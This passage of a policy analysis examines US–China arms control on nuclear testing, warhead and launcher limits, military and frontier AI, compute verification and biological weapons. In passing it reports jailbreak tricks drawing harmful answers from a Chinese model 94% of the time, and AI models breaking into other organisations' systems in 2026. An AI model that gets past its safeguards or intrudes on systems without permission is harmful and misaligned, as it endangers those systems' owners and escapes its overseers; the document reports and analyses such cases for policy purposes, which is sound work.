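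The CTBTO (2026), which monitors the treaty, confirmed that it had detected two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart. Its network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and these events were far below that. It could not assess their cause with confidence from its data alone. The treaty's procedures for settling such disputes apply only once it is in force.

Other evidence is no more decisive. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. It found a signal from the Lop Nur region whose shape could fit an explosion, but said earthquakes can produce similar patterns, especially when the data come mostly from one good station. IBTimes UK's *Washington Declassifies Evidence of Chinese Underground Nuclear Blast* (2026) reports that an analysis of satellite pictures by CSIS, a Washington think tank, was also inconclusive. By mid-February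 no other government had backed the American claim, according to PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026).

China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. Li Song, its ambassador in Vienna, argued that the accusation was disproved because the monitoring body had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). That finding doesn't disprove the accusation, because a network built to identify explosions of 500 tons could miss one of 10 tons. But the time and magnitude (2.75) that American officials have published fit a small earthquake as well as a small bomb. Washington may have better intelligence that it has kept secret, but the public evidence is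 not enough to tell whether China tested a weapon that day.

The answer matters more for trust than for the military balance. According to the 2012 study, tests below 100 tons are useful mainly for checking safety and for simple low-yield designs, while tests between 100 and 1,000 tons can help improve more advanced designs. The alleged preparations would therefore be more serious than the alleged test.

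### The quiet talks of 2026

Officials met quietly about the accusation in Geneva, New York and Casablanca in 2026, and planned another round for October. The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks in September. The two sides were discussing risk reduction and new methods of verification, and were not drafting an arms control agreement, according to a summary of the newspaper's report by the Russian radio station Говорит Москва.

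In October CNN reported that the two sides had discussed visits to each other's nuclear sites, including weapons laboratories in both countries, and that China had raised the idea. Reuters could not verify this, according to AsiaOne's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, CNN reports* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026) reported that senior Chinese officials then denied proposing the visits. Because the denial concerned who proposed the visits, it leaves some room for China to accept them.

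On 1 May the United States, France and Britain publicly made a related proposal for the five nuclear powers to discuss ways of detecting tests "of any yield". There is a good precedent from 1988, when American and Soviet scientists took instruments to each other's test sites and measured one explosion at each. This helped both governments ratify an older treaty that limited the size of underground tests. American and Chinese teams could put seismometers close to the tunnels at Lop Nur and in Nevada without exploding anything. The seismometers would not settle what happened in 2020, but they would make a new test much harder to hide.

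American officials have not made it easy for Beijing to agree. On 8 October, in the same week as the New York meetings, Christopher Yeaw of the State Department gave a public presentation at the UN that several diplomats called "confrontational". He repeated the charge against China and argued that nobody can verify the treaty's ban on explosions of any size. The announcement of the event described the norm against testing as an illusion. If Washington believes that, it is hard to see what Beijing would gain by helping to improve monitoring.

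The United States is meanwhile working on detection by itself. On 30 September it set off chemical explosives underground to learn how to spot low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) links the experiment to the kind of hidden testing that American officials accuse China of. Inviting Chinese scientists to watch the next experiment would be an easy way to start.

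### A fissile material cutoff

A cutoff would stop the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. It would not affect existing stocks, so each country could keep making warheads until its material ran out. In April 2026, the French foreign minister urged the five nuclear powers to discuss such a moratorium.

The two countries' views of a production cutoff reflect their existing stocks. The United States stopped making uranium for weapons in 1964 and plutonium in 1988 because it had plenty, and it could reuse thousands of plutonium cores from old warheads. China has far less material, so a cutoff would probably stop its build-up at some point while barely constraining the United States. Beijing can fairly call that unequal. How soon a cutoff would limit China depends on how much material it already has, which is uncertain. DiNanno said that Russia is helping China to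 make more. If he is right, a cutoff would have to cover foreign supplies as well.

Inspectors already do most of the necessary checks in countries without nuclear weapons, where they measure material on site, compare buildings with the declared plans and keep cameras running. Secret plants are a harder problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that international inspectors depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies to find suspect sites, which they then investigate. China would have to open plants that produce or could produce weapons material to inspectors who might be acting on an American tip.

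### A freeze, and what to count

The freeze that Kimball wants during negotiations would also cover Britain and France. All five countries would keep their nuclear forces, especially long-range missiles and bombers, at their present size and pledge not to load extra warheads onto existing missiles and bombers.

China's objection is that its arsenal is much smaller. In round numbers, the United States has 5,000 warheads and China has 600, so a freeze would fix the ratio at about 8 to 1. If the United States cut 2,000 warheads, as Trump says China has asked, it would have 3,000 and the ratio would fall to 5 to 1. If China also built up to 1,000, the ratio would be 3 to 1.

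But China can reach the 5 to 1 ratio without any agreement, by building up to 1,000 warheads while the United States stays at 5,000. The two countries would then have 6,000 warheads between them, compared with 3,600 if the United States cut to 3,000 and China stopped at 600. An American negotiator could therefore present the deal as a way to reach a ratio that is coming anyway, but with 2,400 fewer warheads. A sceptic would answer that China might keep building after the United States made its cut.

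The figures above count every warhead, including retired ones. The next table repeats the sum using other ways of counting. The launcher figures come from *The 700 Club* (Jeffrey Lewis, 2026), which counts missiles and bombers in service, whether or not they carry warheads.

| What the deal counts | US | China | Ratio now | After a US cut of 2,000 | If China also reaches 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
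| All warheads (rounded) | 5,000 | 600 | 8 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 | 6 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.7 to 1 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 34 | 52 to 1 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Long-range missiles and bombers in service | 659 | about 492 | 1.3 to 1 | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The effect of a 2,000-warhead cut depends on whether retired warheads count, as the first two rows show. If they do, Washington could take 1,342 of the 2,000 from weapons already awaiting dismantlement and give up only 658 usable ones. Its usable stockpile would still be almost five times China's. If only the stockpile counts, Washington would lose more than half of its usable weapons. In his account of the Chinese request, Trump didn't specify which warheads Beijing had in mind, so a negotiator would have to ask.

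Counting only deployed warheads produces the oddest results. The United States can't cut 2,000 of them because it has only 1,770. A freeze would preserve a US advantage of 52 to 1, yet China could keep building as many warheads as it liked if it stored the new ones. An equal ceiling would restrain China even less. By the estimates above, New START's old limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would require the United States to remove about 220, while China could deploy its entire arsenal and then add 930 more.

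IBTimes UK quotes Yeaw as saying in February 2026 that China "may achieve parity within the next four or five years". To match the American stockpile in five years, China would have to add more than 600 warheads a year, about twelve times its average since 2019. The claim may refer to launchers instead, since China already has three-quarters as many as the United States.

Washington would therefore gain most from a freeze on the total stockpile, which would stop the Chinese build-up and preserve the American lead. China would gain most from an equal limit on launchers or deployed warheads, which would recognise it as an equal and leave room for its arsenal to grow. But American officials have their own objection to a freeze. DiNanno said the end of New START freed the United States to expand its forces if the president so decides, and Kimball's pledge would remove that freedom.

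### Adding Russia

The United States has 5,000 warheads and leads China by 8 to 1, but Russia has about 5,400, so Russia and China together have 6,000. A freeze among the three would make the US shortfall permanent. If the United States alone cut 2,000 warheads to satisfy China, it would have 3,000 against 6,000. If Russia also cut 2,000, the United States would face a combined 4,000, or 4,400 if China then built up to 1,000.

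Every warhead the United States gives up in a deal with China is one it no longer has against Russia. An American president could plausibly offer China a large cut only if Russia joined in, which gives Russia a say over a US–China bargain.

The United States has 1,770 deployed warheads, almost as many as the 1,830 that Russia and China have together. But these counts leave out most of Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. DiNanno complained that New START covered almost all deployed American weapons and only a fraction of Russia's. He wants the next agreement to cover every Russian weapon and the Chinese build-up. Each demand is reasonable on its own, but together they would require a far more ambitious treaty than any the United States has signed.

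Adding up the two rivals' warheads can also mislead. An arsenal deters if enough of it would survive an attack and get through, and that doesn't require as many warheads as the attackers have. If American planners want 500 warheads to survive for use against each rival, they need 1,000 survivors whether the rivals have 4,000 warheads between them or 6,000. The rivals' totals matter only if the extra warheads could destroy more American ones, and neither country can do much against submarines it can't find. This is a good argument against matching the two arsenals warhead for warhead, but senators would be hard to persuade, as would allies who compare the totals.

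### A ceiling on launchers

Lewis thinks the presidents could avoid most of these problems by capping missiles and bombers instead of warheads. Each would state that his country will have no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the former New START limit, as long as the other two do the same. He wants this to be a political commitment, with no treaty or inspectors, and each country would only have to list which of its systems count.

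All three countries are already below the limit, so none would have to scrap any launchers. By Lewis's figures, the United States could add 41, Russia 160 and China about 208. If China put a missile in every silo it has dug, it would have about 642 launchers and room for fewer than 60 more, so the ceiling would start to constrain it fairly soon if it kept digging. Lewis mainly argues that without a ceiling, China's growth will push the United States and then Russia to expand, and that such programmes are very hard to stop once governments have paid for them.

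He acknowledges that rules written for American and Russian forces fit China badly, particularly its empty silos and H-6N bombers. He also acknowledges that a cap on launchers doesn't stop China from making more warheads and putting several on each missile. Putting three on each of its roughly 400 land-based missiles would take 1,200 warheads.

Beijing would have to drop its refusal to discuss limits with Washington and Moscow, and reveal more than it likes. Union of Concerned Scientists analyst Robert Rust notes that Chinese experts expect any agreement with Washington to reduce risks rather than cap forces as New START did. In return, China would get the same limit as the two superpowers without giving up any missiles. That is attractive to Beijing, but it is probably the feature that US senators would attack first. Moscow may be the easiest of the three to persuade, since it already says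 it will keep to New START's limits if the United States does.

This ceiling looks the most achievable of the numerical limits proposed. It would restrain the part of the build-up that takes longest to reverse, and the three governments could check it with satellites they already have.

### Silos, trucks and bunkers

Silos are the easiest launchers to count. Researchers outside government found China's new silo fields in 2021 in commercial satellite pictures. But such pictures can't show whether a closed silo has a missile inside. The simplest solution is to count every silo as full, which adds about 150 launchers to China's total. Alternatively, China could open the lids of a few silos, chosen by the Americans, while a satellite passed overhead.

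Mobile missile launchers are trucks that survive by being hard to find. The 1991 START treaty required each side to keep them at declared bases when they weren't on exercise or patrol. Several times a year, each side could ask the other to park some of them in the open, with the garage roofs drawn back, for satellites to photograph. Under the same treaty and the earlier INF Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory and counted the missiles that left it. Counting at the factory shows how many missiles exist without revealing where they are, so this method might suit China better.

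*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes "cooperative technical means" now that inspections have ended. Satellite images from governments and companies would partly replace visiting inspectors. This seems the right direction for China, which has never let foreign inspectors count its nuclear weapons. The approach would work for launchers but not for the warheads on top of them.

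New START's inspectors counted those warheads. Each side could make up to 18 visits a year. Ten could be to bases with deployed weapons, where, according to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors counted the missiles or bombers, then picked one and checked how many warheads it carried. The hosts covered the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. The other eight visits were to sites that held only non-deployed missiles, launchers and bombers. Both sides also reported the actual number of warheads loaded, according to the Arms Control Association's *Deter and Downsize*, so inspectors could compare their counts with the declared figures.

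Ten random inspections a year work quite well against large-scale cheating, even with hundreds of missiles. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors picked ten missiles at random each year. The chance of missing every altered missile is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%, so inspectors would have about a 65% chance of detecting the cheating within one year and 88% within two. If only one missile in a hundred had extra warheads, the chance of detection in the first year would be less than 10%, but cheating on that scale would hardly change the nuclear balance.

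New START never limited warheads in storage. This was a serious gap for the United States and Russia, but a treaty with China that had the same gap would leave out nearly the whole Chinese arsenal, since inspectors who checked only missiles would miss about 19 of every 20 warheads. A stored warhead is small enough to move in a lorry, and satellites cannot see it inside a building. To verify a cap on the whole stockpile, each side would have to declare its bunkers, let foreign inspectors in, and prove that a sealed container held a real warhead without revealing how the warhead works. Laboratories have studied that last step for decades, but no treaty has used it. Lewis judges that China has never accepted inspections this intrusive "in any context".

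## Negotiating limits on AI

Unlike a stored warhead, which is hard to find but can only be in one place at a time, an AI model is a file, and a copy works as well as the original. American and Chinese negotiators would therefore have to start by deciding what to limit. The four serious candidates are AI in nuclear command, weapons that choose their own targets, the dangerous abilities of models that companies release, and the training of stronger models.

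The Lima commitment on nuclear weapons is the only joint limit the two governments have published on any of these. The draft rules below state the main proposals in the kind of wording a negotiator would need.

| What the rule limits | Draft rule | Could the other side see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| AI in nuclear command | Neither side will launch a nuclear weapon unless a human leader has ordered it and two officers have each acted by hand to carry out the order. | Not from outside |
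| Autonomous weapons | No uncrewed ship, aircraft or vehicle will fire on the other side's forces unless a named commander has approved that attack. | Rarely |
| Released models | No company will release a model, or its weights, until the model has passed agreed tests for help with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. | Often, because the other side can test a public model itself |
| Training | No developer will train a model with more than an agreed amount of compute unless both governments consent. | Probably at a large site, probably not at many small ones |

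### Human control of nuclear launches

The nuclear rule is the easiest to agree on, because both governments have already accepted the principle. Perry World House argues for starting with it because armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement would not go out of date within months. It adds that companies developed much of the technology, so its testing standards are partly public and negotiators could cite them without describing secret programmes. Mike Lyons, an army veteran, argues in *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (RealClearWire, 2026) that the pledge should be in a written agreement that each side can verify as rigorously as the superpowers once verified warhead counts.

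The rule would be worth checking only if it covered more than the Lima commitment, which is about the *decision* to use nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), the retired American general Jack Shanahan lists five functions that US doctrine includes in nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces. If a program misread satellite data as an attack and a president ordered a launch because of it, that would not break the Lima commitment, because a human would have made the decision.

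In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the system was wrong and reported a malfunction. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, worries that an officer who trusted an AI system too much would be less likely to do the same.

American policy already has broader wording. In its 2022 nuclear review, which Horowitz quotes, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. If the Trump administration still stands by that promise, it would give up nothing by asking Beijing to match it.

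Listing every system the rule covers would be much harder. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and Shanahan is also concerned about the intelligence and conventional systems that feed information into them. A complete list would also show the other side's hackers what to target. It would be more practical to start with the last steps before a launch, which involve fewer systems, and to require for those steps a physical action that no software can perform.

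Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, proposes a formal commitment to human control, automated "firebreaks" that stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation, regular reports by military officials on how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. Neither government is likely to let foreign auditors into a working command post. They might agree to demonstrate the manual steps on a training console, which would show that a human can control the launch but not that the real system cannot bypass the human.

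A precedent from 1999 may suit China better than audits. Washington and Moscow feared that the Y2K bug would cause false missile warnings, so Russian and American officers monitored the warning data together in Colorado over the new year. Neither side had to show the other its code. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that working-level experts define what human control means in practice. Those experts could also discuss an arrangement like the one in Colorado.

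Sceptics can object that such a rule forbids something nobody plans to do. In September 2025 Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. A year later Kimball wrote that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. He may have meant tools that feed information to commanders, which only the broader wording would affect.

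Horowitz's more serious objection is that a government unsure whether its missiles would survive a first strike has more reason to automate its response, and so less reason to sign. This applies more to China than to the United States, so Golden Dome could hinder an AI agreement in this way too.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

According to CNAS, militaries already use AI to plan and target strikes, as American forces have done in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. CNAS considers military AI the most tractable subject for the US and Chinese governments because both want to avoid unintended escalation. However, China does not support the principles for military AI that Washington launched in 2023, though CNAS counts 54 countries besides the US that do. In February 2026 both powers declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other countries signed at a conference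 in Spain.

Foreign Policy (2022) reported that China has supported a ban at the United Nations, but only on weapons that nobody can recall once started and that kill indiscriminately. Few commanders would want such weapons, so the ban would forbid very little.

The two sides also lack a common vocabulary. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) notes that Chinese experts have begun to define "meaningful human control", a term that American experts don't use. American and Chinese experts have met unofficially since 2019 and keep parallel glossaries of AI terms, one by each team. According to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), they published the first version in August 2024 and had added ten terms by January 2026. Official talks will probably go more slowly, because these experts have no weapons at stake and officials would.

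Even an agreed definition would be very hard to enforce. A drone that waits for a commander's approval can have the same airframe, sensors and explosives as one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other between flights. Commanders also have a good reason to want drones that don't need approval, because one that does becomes useless if the enemy jams its radio link.

A narrower rule would ban nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines and bombers. It has a better chance of success because building and testing the new vehicles would take years, and satellites might notice the work. Horowitz reports that the United States decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its B-21 bomber, while Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon. The United States would therefore give up little by accepting the rule, but the rule would do much more good if Russia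 joined.

### Models that companies release

A release rule is mainly meant to keep dangerous tools from criminals and terrorists. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers misuse by such groups the most promising subject for early cooperation and suggests starting with cyberattacks and biology.

Of the four rules, this one is the easiest to check when a company publishes its model's weights. American government researchers have already tested a 2025 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek without needing an inspector or China's permission. Standard tricks for getting round a model's safeguards produced harmful answers 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models, according to Christina Knight and Scott Singer's *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026).

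China can't test the strongest American models itself. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and in July 2026 Washington still restricted the later Mythos 5 to approved American users. If the two countries agreed on a release rule, Washington could test most Chinese models itself, but Beijing would have to trust American test results or rely on a tester that both sides accepted. Britain's AI Security Institute is one possible tester, since Knight and Singer suggest that it could discuss risk management with both countries.

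The strongest objection is that open weights are part of China's business model. Almost all Chinese models have downloadable weights, and Chinese companies use them to get their technology built into other countries' software. MacCarthy and Schonander think Beijing would see pressure to restrict these models as a disguised attempt to hold China back. They add that American policy also encourages open models. But CNAS reports that Beijing has announced draft export controls that could signal a move away from open weights.

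The two governments would also have to agree on the tests. Chinese regulators have traditionally cared most about *content security*, or keeping models from producing politically unwelcome text, and Lonergan notes that Beijing sees AI as a risk to the Communist Party as well as to international security. Washington could not accept political tests, but the two governments' concerns still overlap a good deal. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models in seven areas of extreme risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

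A rule on releasing models, however, doesn't cover a model that a company or an army keeps for itself, so it offers little protection to a government that fears its rival more than it fears criminals.

### Training stronger models

A limit on training would cover secret models as well as public ones, and comes closest to the arms control Ferguson wants. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the most complete drafts, would put AI chips under continuous monitoring at declared sites. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk have backed Dario Amodei's call for slower development, according to the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*.

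Neither government agrees with calls to limit AI development. Trump rejected calls to slow down and wrote that whoever wins AI, wins. Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Dodge and Hochberg attribute the growing investment in AI to its potential to amplify a state's power. That potential is also the main reason to expect both governments to resist a cap. A cap would also stop useful work, since a model that could help develop a weapon might also help design a drug.

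Even if both presidents came to support limits on AI, each country would still have to show the other that it was complying, which depends mostly on computer chips.

### Counting chips instead of software

The SALT negotiators could count missile silos because each one took months to build and stayed in place. Software can't be counted this way. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Its owner can copy it without anyone outside noticing. The owner can also use the same model to look for flaws in a power grid's software, either to fix or exploit them.

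Chips are much easier to track because they are expensive, they use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make the best ones. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out that, besides TSMC, the industry depends on the Dutch company ASML for all the most advanced chip-printing machines and on three firms for the fast memory that AI chips need. They compare eight plans for enforcing AI agreements, seven of which would use on-site inspectors. The 2025 plan by Harack and colleagues combines inspectors with checks at chip factories, satellite surveillance and protection for whistleblowers.

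In practice, a check on a training limit would have five steps.

1. *Declare the sites.* Each government lists every data centre above an agreed size, with the serial numbers of its chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the rest of the job into two questions. Did the declared computing match what its owner reported, and did anyone do computing that they never declared?

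2. *Count the chips.* Inspectors compare serial numbers with the list. They also have to switch the machines on. American prosecutors allege that smugglers linked to the server company Super Micro filled a data centre with dummy servers, complete with copied serial-number stickers, after shipping the real ones to China. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe another check that uses the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 400 km away. Its owner can slow the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer.

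3. *Look for undeclared sites.* Satellites can spot the cooling equipment of a large data centre, and power companies' records can show unusual demand. Koopmanschap and Barten judge satellites reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. They may fail below that size.

4. *Check the records of training runs.* The owner keeps a log of what each group of chips did. Inspectors choose parts of the log at random and run them again to see whether they get the same result. They also compare the total with the site's power use.

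5. *Inspect on suspicion.* Either side can ask for a short-notice visit to a site that looks wrong. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows these "challenge inspections" from the treaty that bans chemical weapons. In that treaty's first quarter-century, no member ever asked for one, partly because such a request amounts to a public accusation.

The comparison in the fourth step can reveal a lot of hidden computing. A site with 29,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, can perform about 10^24 operations a day. If the logs accounted for only 70% of that, but the power meters showed that the chips were working all the time, the missing 30% would add up to a secret run of 10^26 operations in about 11 months. Inspectors who checked the records every quarter would have three chances to notice the run before it finished.

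Some of these tools could be used much sooner than others. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Baker and colleagues think whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary spying would also need little preparation, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Avellar and Grunewald expect the United States could implement their location checks in about a year.

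Methods for proving what a chip did are much less advanced. Baker and colleagues expect that, until researchers make substantial progress, a cheat could get round devices built into chips or attached to them. One recent idea is to record everything that passes through a data centre's link to the outside world, so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) explains how this could provide raw evidence of what the chips were used for, but it does not address undeclared sites.

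Any check built into the chip also poses a political problem, because each side would have to trust the other's hardware. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security "backdoors" in a chip made for the Chinese market. American officials would presumably be just as suspicious of a monitoring device from Huawei. Power meters and cameras that both sides had taken apart and approved would be easier to accept. The draft treaty on superintelligence cites the INF Treaty's monitoring outside missile factories as a precedent, and suggests that power use, heat and network traffic could provide similar clues about a data centre.

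### A run of 10^26 operations

A natural example is a limit of 10^26 operations, the threshold for coverage under California's law on frontier AI. An H100 chip can in theory perform about 10^15 operations a second, but it might reach only 40% of that in a real training run, so the calculation assumes 4 × 10^14.

- 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 a second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 2.9 million chip-days.
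- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips.

At roughly 1 kilowatt per chip, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use, the cluster would need about 29 megawatts. Satellites can reliably find much smaller clusters, so a country that trained such a model on one site would probably get caught.

A country could instead spread the work across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together over a network. Six such sites would provide 30,000 chips, and each would use only 5 megawatts. A country willing to wait longer could use 9,000 chips at a single site for about 320 days and also stay under 10 megawatts.

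The chips for a secret training run already exist at sites that nobody has mapped. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold 15% of the world's estimated 20.2 million advanced AI chips. An intelligence agency should be able to do much better, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and could identify the owners of 15.7 million of the chips. But about 3.4 million chips outside China belong to smaller companies or unknown owners, and a secret run would need fewer than 1% of those.

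Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that tracking new chips and supervising known sites would remain feasible for a long time, while finding hidden chips would become impossible first. This is a reason to start counting early, since each year of delay adds millions of chips to find later. If both governments recorded every chip as it left the factory, the unrecorded stock would gradually wear out and become obsolete.

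### How a fixed threshold weakens

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, close to the pace that Epoch AI estimated for the decade to 2023. The table shows how much compute it would take in later years to match a model that needs 10^26 operations to train when the two sides sign.

| Years after signing | Operations needed | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
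|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 29,000 | 29 MW |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 9,600 | 10 MW |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,200 | 3 MW |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1 MW |

After one year, the cluster would be at the edge of what satellites can find. After three years, it would use about as much power as a large office building. Meanwhile, a developer who used the full 10^26 operations allowed could train a model that would have needed 27 times as much compute when the agreement began.

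Negotiators could lower the compute limit every year to keep up with technical progress, but this would make cheating easier to hide and bring many more companies under the rule. They could keep the limit where it is and accept that it slows development without stopping it. Or they could base the rule on what a model can do, and use compute only to decide which models need testing. The last option seems best, because compute is easy to measure before training starts and abilities are easier to measure afterwards. It still depends on tests that both sides accept, and a low score can mean that the testers missed an ability.

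Downloadable weights also weaken the limit, because anyone with a copy of a finished model can skip the expensive training. Distillation offers companies another short cut. The terabyte model described above would fit in the memory of 16 chips with 80 gigabytes each, too few for any data centre inspection to find, and a user could remove its safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. A training agreement that allowed companies to publish the weights of their strongest models would therefore restrain the two governments while leaving everyone else free to use the results.

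A verified cap on training is therefore unlikely in the near future, even if both governments wanted one. Inspectors could check a limit on very large runs at declared sites reasonably well, which would be useful because the most capable models usually come from the largest clusters. These inspections would not be enough for a government that believed a secret run could give it permanent superiority.

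### What could start now

Because limits on training are so hard to check, most specialists recommend modest first steps. The two governments have already agreed in principle on one, a channel for reporting AI incidents, and they have more reason to use it than they did a year ago. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic found that its own models had compromised three other organisations that month. The German Marshall Fund lists similar incidents since then involving Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3.

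Both countries have models that can cause trouble abroad, and the channel between their governments mostly needs a rule on when to use it. The two governments might agree to notify each other within 24 hours if an AI system run from their territory enters a computer in the other country without permission, or if its developer can no longer stop it. Such a rule would be partly checkable, because the country that suffered the break-in would often know about it. The main difficulty is that an intelligence agency may have ordered the break-in and would then want to report it as an accident, and a few false reports would make the channel useless.

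Shared testing is the other popular proposal. Knight and Singer want the two countries to compare how they look for dangers without revealing what they find. They could discuss how to organise a *red team*, a group that tries to make a model misbehave, but keep its most effective tricks secret. They could also agree on laboratory trials that use harmless substitutes for dangerous materials to measure whether a model helps people with little training do difficult biology.

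*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel". As MacCarthy and Schonander describe it, each country would adopt the safeguards it considers useful for itself, whether or not the other did the same, and tell the other about them. This avoids the verification problem but leaves out any safeguard that a government would adopt only if its rival did too. The Center for American Progress wants the talks to cover the risk that humans lose control of the most advanced models, which competitive pressure makes especially hard to handle in parallel.

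Sharing AI safety techniques can also help a rival. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many of them have other uses. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, would also make it a better weapon. The usual precedent for sharing safety technology is the coded lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon, an idea that American scientists shared with the Soviet Union. RAND finds that earlier contacts helped that exchange succeed, and that a lack of them hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. This history supports holding routine technical meetings now, so that officials know whom to call if they later have something urgent to share.

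For military AI, Horowitz proposes an "autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which Washington and Moscow signed at the same 1972 summit as SALT I. During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships had regularly harassed each other, and some had collided. The agreement required captains to stay clear of the other side's formations, banned mock attacks, and set up yearly meetings where the two navies reviewed their complaints. It didn't limit the number of ships. Horowitz says it only mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict, but the navies kept meeting after détente collapsed.

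In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone that was collecting ocean data in the South China Sea. China returned it five days later, and the dispute ended quickly. If an armed American drone rammed a Chinese ship, the dispute would be much more serious, and Beijing would have to decide within hours whether someone had ordered the collision.

A new agreement could avoid the problem of checking software by regulating only how uncrewed ships and aircraft behave. It could require them to signal that they are uncrewed, keep a set distance from crewed craft, and never practise attacks on them. Radar and cameras would record violations whether a person or a program was steering. The agreement could also set out how quickly each side must explain a collision and how it gets its drone back.

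China may resist, because its officers have long complained that safety rules make American forces more comfortable operating near the Chinese coast. Earlier arrangements also had limited success. The two militaries agreed in 1998 to hold regular talks on safety at sea, but in 2001 a Chinese fighter and an American surveillance plane collided, killing the Chinese pilot. Beijing suspended the talks in 2022 because the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed in 2024.

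Those talks are still the obvious place to discuss drones, since the officers already know each other and could discuss the subject without revealing any code. Horowitz expects an agreement of this kind to work best in peacetime. During a war over Taiwan, either navy might prefer to hide which of its drones were under human control.

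## Negotiating on biological weapons

The United States and China have both accepted the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), so their negotiators would not have to decide what to forbid, as they do for nuclear weapons and AI. The BWC covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes any that an AI model helped to design. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic proposed such a ban in September 2026, but most of what he asked for is already in the treaty. Because the treaty gives members no way to check whether others comply, talks on biology would be about compliance, openness and who can get hold of dangerous tools.

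The ban also depends on purpose. Members may keep dangerous germs for "prophylactic, protective, or other peaceful purposes", such as testing a vaccine. A flask of anthrax bacteria can therefore be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another, and negotiators have nothing like missile silos to count.

### The ban and the Soviet programme

President Nixon gave up American biological weapons in November 1969. The BWC opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union among its first members. At about the same time, Soviet leaders greatly expanded their biological weapons programme behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme.

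In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The United States could use satellites to count Soviet missiles but not to see what was growing inside a building. Western governments learned how big the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after one of its senior scientists defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence in 1992.

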